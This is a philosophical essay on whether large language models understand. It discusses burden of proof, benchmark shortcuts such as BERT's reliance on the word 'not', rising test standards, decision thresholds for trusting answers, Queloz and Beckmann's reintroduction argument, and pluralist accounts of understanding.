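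Millière and Buckner say that background assumptions about meaning and the mind, often unstated, determine which evidence counts as relevant. They distinguish facts about a model before training, such as its design, its training data and what it is trained to do, from facts about the trained model, such as its answers and internal workings. Someone who thinks words get their meaning only from contact with the world can judge a text-only model before it is trained, while someone who thinks meaning depends on how a system uses words has to examine the trained model first.

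It is useful to ask each side what finding about the trained model would change its mind. If a sceptic says nothing would, the argument should move to her theory of meaning, because further experiments on LLMs won't change her view. The same goes for an enthusiast who would explain away any failure.

A disagreement about the burden of proof can look like a disagreement about probabilities. Suppose Maya and Tom both think there is a 50% chance that a chatbot understands. Maya says we should treat it as understanding until someone shows that it doesn't, and Tom says we should treat it as not understanding until someone shows that it does. Asking each of them for a probability would show that they disagree only about what to do without better evidence.

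The philosophers discussed earlier also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Grzankowski and colleagues place it on anyone who says that a missing feature rules out a mental capacity, whereas many sceptics place it on anyone who attributes a mind to a computer program. Neither rule is right for every purpose. Courts require stronger proof to imprison someone than to make them pay damages, because wrongful imprisonment is the worse mistake. We can defend a default about chatbots in the same way only if we know what the judgment will be used for.

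### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Schlangen says that "the evidence underspecifies the understanding". Even a long run of answers usually fits more than one account of how a system produced them, so people who favour different accounts draw opposite conclusions from results they all accept.

Mitchell and Krakauer give an example from a benchmark of everyday arguments. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't be barred from full citizenship for life. The system has to choose which statement fits the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, a language model from before the age of chatbots, did nearly as well as people. Other researchers found that it could have done so without following the arguments, because certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When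 they changed the dataset so that these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than random guessing.

Failures can be ambiguous too. Ullman took a model's mistake about popcorn in a transparent bag as a sign that it couldn't work out what people believe. Keller and Eisenmann describe later work by Pi and colleagues (2025), who found that many of the mistakes LLMs made on such problems seemed to come from not inferring that a person can see into a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the mistakes went away. A model that needs this hint lacks some ordinary knowledge about bags, but it may still be able to track beliefs.

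When people disagree because a model's behaviour is ambiguous, their rival accounts will predict different results in some new test, and running that test should narrow the dispute. This happened with BERT and with the Manhattan taxi network, where researchers looked inside a model that seemed to have an incoherent map and found an accurate one. If people agree on the mechanism and still disagree about understanding, their disagreement needs a different explanation. Ambiguous behaviour still helps to keep the general debate going, because developers release new models before researchers have finished testing the old ones.

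### Standards that rise with the systems

Enthusiasts often complain that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. The history of benchmarks gives this complaint some support. Keller and Eisenmann recount how BERT and similar models quickly came close to full marks on SQuAD, a test of question answering, and GLUE, a test of language understanding. Researchers replaced these with SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE, and newer models soon mastered those too. By June 2023, according to Schlangen, the best model scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, against 89.8 for people. He points out that either machines had achieved general language understanding or the tests had failed to capture what it involves. Most researchers concluded that the tests were at fault.

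Something similar has happened with consciousness. The philosopher Colin Klein, who co-wrote SciTechDaily's *Could Bees and ChatGPT Be Conscious?*, says that five years ago holding a conversation seemed an almost ironclad test of consciousness. By that standard, conscious machines would now be all around us. Klein and his colleagues prefer to look at how a system processes information, because outward behaviour can be misleading.

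Raising the standard can be the right response when a machine passes a test. Nobody should keep using a test after finding that the word "not" gives away the answers. This objection was just as good before BERT took the test, though nobody had noticed it. Rejecting a test only because a machine passed it is much less reasonable. Someone who does so assumes that machines don't understand, and would have to reject every test that a machine passed.

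When a machine unexpectedly passes a test of understanding, we should revise our opinion of both the machine and the test. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model understands and an 80% chance that her test is good rather than weak. A system without understanding would pass a good test 1% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, while a system that understands would pass either 90% of the time. If the model passes, her estimate of the chance that it understands should rise from 10% to 48%, and her estimate of the chance that the test is weak should rise from 20% to 58%.

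A skeptic is right to look for a better test after a model passes one, and it is unfair to accuse her of moving the goalposts. But she can't attribute the whole result to a weak test and leave her opinion of the model unchanged. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat every pass as a sign of understanding and every failure as a sign of an unfair question.

### What depends on the verdict

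People ask whether a machine understands because they want to decide something, and they aren't all deciding the same thing. Suppose, to keep things simple, that an answer is right if the chatbot understands the problem and wrong if it doesn't. Let *p* be our credence that it understands, *B* the benefit of relying on a right answer, and *C* the cost of relying on a wrong one. We should rely on the answer if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

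*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

A student checking her homework with a chatbot might gain about as much from a right answer as she would lose from a wrong one, so she needs a credence above 0.5 that it understands before she relies on it. For a doctor, a wrong answer might do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so she needs a credence above 0.9. If both have a credence of 0.7, the student may say that the chatbot understands well enough and the doctor may say that it doesn't, although they agree about how likely it is to understand. We can test whether this explains a disagreement by giving both people the same decision and seeing whether they still disagree.

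Whether to trust a machine's answer and whether to feel moral concern for the machine are more deeply different questions. A newborn baby understands almost nothing, but how we treat her matters a great deal. A program could give reliable medical advice without having any interests to harm. Someone who refuses to say that a chatbot understands may be resisting the idea that we owe it something, while someone who says it understands may only mean that it is good at chemistry.

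The public seems to separate these questions to some extent. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, judging separately whether each could do right or wrong and whether others could treat it rightly or wrongly. Participants held a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, which is different from thinking that we could wrong the car. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also distinguishes attributing experience, such as emotions, from attributing intelligence, such as reasoning. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, the attributions in that study predicted trust in a model's advice differently from judgements of intelligence alone.

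Mistaken verdicts do harm in both areas. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that people who wrongly attribute mental states to LLMs may trust them and empathise with them when they shouldn't, and perhaps neglect other people. A verdict limited to one purpose, such as "it understands this subject well enough for us to rely on its answers", reduces the risk that people will draw a moral conclusion from it.

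### The reintroduction argument

If so many disputes about understanding depend on words and purposes, we might do better to stop asking whether machines understand. Queloz and Beckmann discuss two groups who would agree, which they call indifferentists and deflationists. Indifferentists think the question doesn't matter as long as a model produces good outputs. Deflationists think that LLMs never understand and should be described only in mathematical or statistical terms. Queloz and Beckmann's reply, the reintroduction argument, is that anyone who has to tell trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones will end up rebuilding the concept of understanding under another name.

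In one thought experiment, a doctor consults an AI model about a puzzling patient, receives an intriguing diagnosis, and has to decide how far to trust it. Knowing that the model is a mathematical function that turns text into probabilities for the next token doesn't help her decide, because that is equally true when the model gives a ludicrous diagnosis. Knowing that the model matches patterns isn't enough either. Some patterns reflect the causes and effects of the disease and others are only conventions of medical writing, so she needs to know which kind the model is using.

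She then looks for signs that the model is using the right kind. Queloz and Beckmann point out that each thing she might look for is already central to some philosophical account of understanding.

| What the doctor asks about the model | The account of understanding it resembles |
|---|---|
| Would its answer change if the causes of the disease were different? | Knowing what would happen if things had been different |
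| Would it still succeed if the case were new, or the details that don't matter changed? | Hills's set of abilities |
| Does the diagnosis fit what it says about the course and treatment of the disease? | Grasping how things are connected |
| Has it found a rule that covers many cases? | Compression or unification |

The doctor is drawing much the same distinctions as someone who uses the word "understands", though she hasn't used it herself. In Chalmers's terms, a substantial question remains after we bar the word. This is a strong reply to anyone who says the whole debate is about words.

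### Whether reliability is enough

An indifferentist can answer that the doctor needs only a track record, which medicine has often relied on. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked. They had a good enough reason to prescribe it because they knew it relieved pain.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that a record of success is too coarse. Suppose two models each score 95% on a test in which one case in ten is rare. The first gets 95% of both the common and the rare cases right. The second gets 99% of the common cases right but only 59% of the rare ones. A doctor who asks about a rare case should trust the first model much more, but she can't learn this from the overall scores.

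The indifferentist can fix this example by scoring rare cases separately. In 20 rare cases, we would expect the first model to get 19 right and the second about 12, so a hospital could soon tell them apart without examining how either works. When a system handles many similar questions and someone checks a random sample of its answers, its track record may be enough.

It is harder to decide which past cases are similar to the present one. The patient may be pregnant, have a liver condition and take a new drug, and perhaps no earlier patient had all three. The doctor has to ignore some of these differences to find any record. But which ones she can safely ignore depends on what is causing the illness, which she was using the model to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know about the process that produces the answers, which persists from one case to the next.

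This is their best argument, but the history of aspirin shows its limits as well as its strength. Doctors gave aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox for years before researchers linked this use to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the liver and brain. A long record of safe use in adults hadn't revealed the danger, but knowing how aspirin relieves pain wouldn't have revealed it either. Researchers found it by collecting data about children, so extending a track record is sometimes the best way to fill a gap in it.

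The doctor may also be able to check the answer. If the model suggests testing the patient's urine for protein, she can order the test, which is cheap and harmless. When she can verify a suggestion, she can use it without knowing whether the model understood the case. She needs to trust the model only when checking is impossible, too slow or too expensive, though that is also when its advice would save her the most work.

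A deflationist can instead accept that the doctor must ask about the process and still deny that this has anything to do with understanding. Before engineers use a program to calculate the stresses in a new bridge, they check that its equations cover high winds as well as heavy traffic. They want to know whether the program captures the dependencies that matter and will work on a new case, but if it passes, they don't conclude that it understands bridges.

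Queloz and Beckmann would answer that someone who draws all the distinctions that "understands" usually marks has effectively conceded the debate. That seems right about the part of the debate about trust, but it doesn't cover other things people mean by the word, such as having an experience or taking responsibility for what one says. The reintroduction argument therefore works well against someone who says we never need to ask how a model reaches its answers. Someone who asks that question carefully but won't call the result "understanding" can accept nearly all of the argument, and disagrees with Queloz and Beckmann only about how to use the word.

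### More than one kind of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that both sides may be describing something real. They associate human understanding with concepts, meaning mental models of things, situations and causes. These models are compressed, so people need little data to build them and can apply them to new situations. LLMs draw on more statistical correlations than a human mind could hold. Mitchell and Krakauer think this could count as a new form of understanding, and they expect the number of such forms to keep growing.

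They illustrate the human kind of understanding with the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the planets' movements by adding circles to circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. Each step gave a more compact account, and Newton's also gave a cause. They mention AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as possible examples of another kind. These programs make extraordinarily good predictions and seem to have an "alien" intuition.

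On this view, asking whether LLMs understand is like asking whether fish breathe. Fish take oxygen from water and people take it from air, and once we know how each does it, we can predict where each will struggle to breathe. Mitchell and Krakauer expect LLMs to do best on problems that need a vast amount of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited but the causes are clear. Maya could then say the chatbot has one kind of understanding, and Tom could say it lacks another, without contradicting each other.

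It is hard to say why all these things are kinds of understanding. In the 1870s, Lord Kelvin designed a machine of wheels and pulleys that predicted the tides very well. If successful prediction is a kind of understanding, his machine understood the tides, which almost nobody would accept. If prediction isn't enough, we need to know what LLMs have that the machine lacked. The natural answers are that LLMs cope with a wide range of subjects, handle new cases and connect facts. People were already arguing about these features, so the proposal doesn't avoid the problem of the criterion.

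The boundary between the two kinds may not match the boundary between people and machines either. The small network that learned modular addition began by memorising sums, then replaced them with a compact general procedure. This was a small step of the kind that led from Ptolemy to Kepler, and it happened while the network was learning to predict answers. People often rely on associations they can't explain. Mitchell and Krakauer were also writing about the models of 2022, which they thought had shown only limited sparks of humanlike abilities such as reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Keller and Eisenmann report that by 2025 LLMs were performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants solve unfamiliar problems.

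Pluralism is most useful when each kind of understanding comes with a prediction. If a student learns that the chatbot has the kind that works for familiar substances but fails when someone invents a new one, the student can decide whether to trust it about ice, and Maya and Tom can test the prediction by asking about glorp. The student couldn't decide this after hearing only that the chatbot has "its own kind of understanding".
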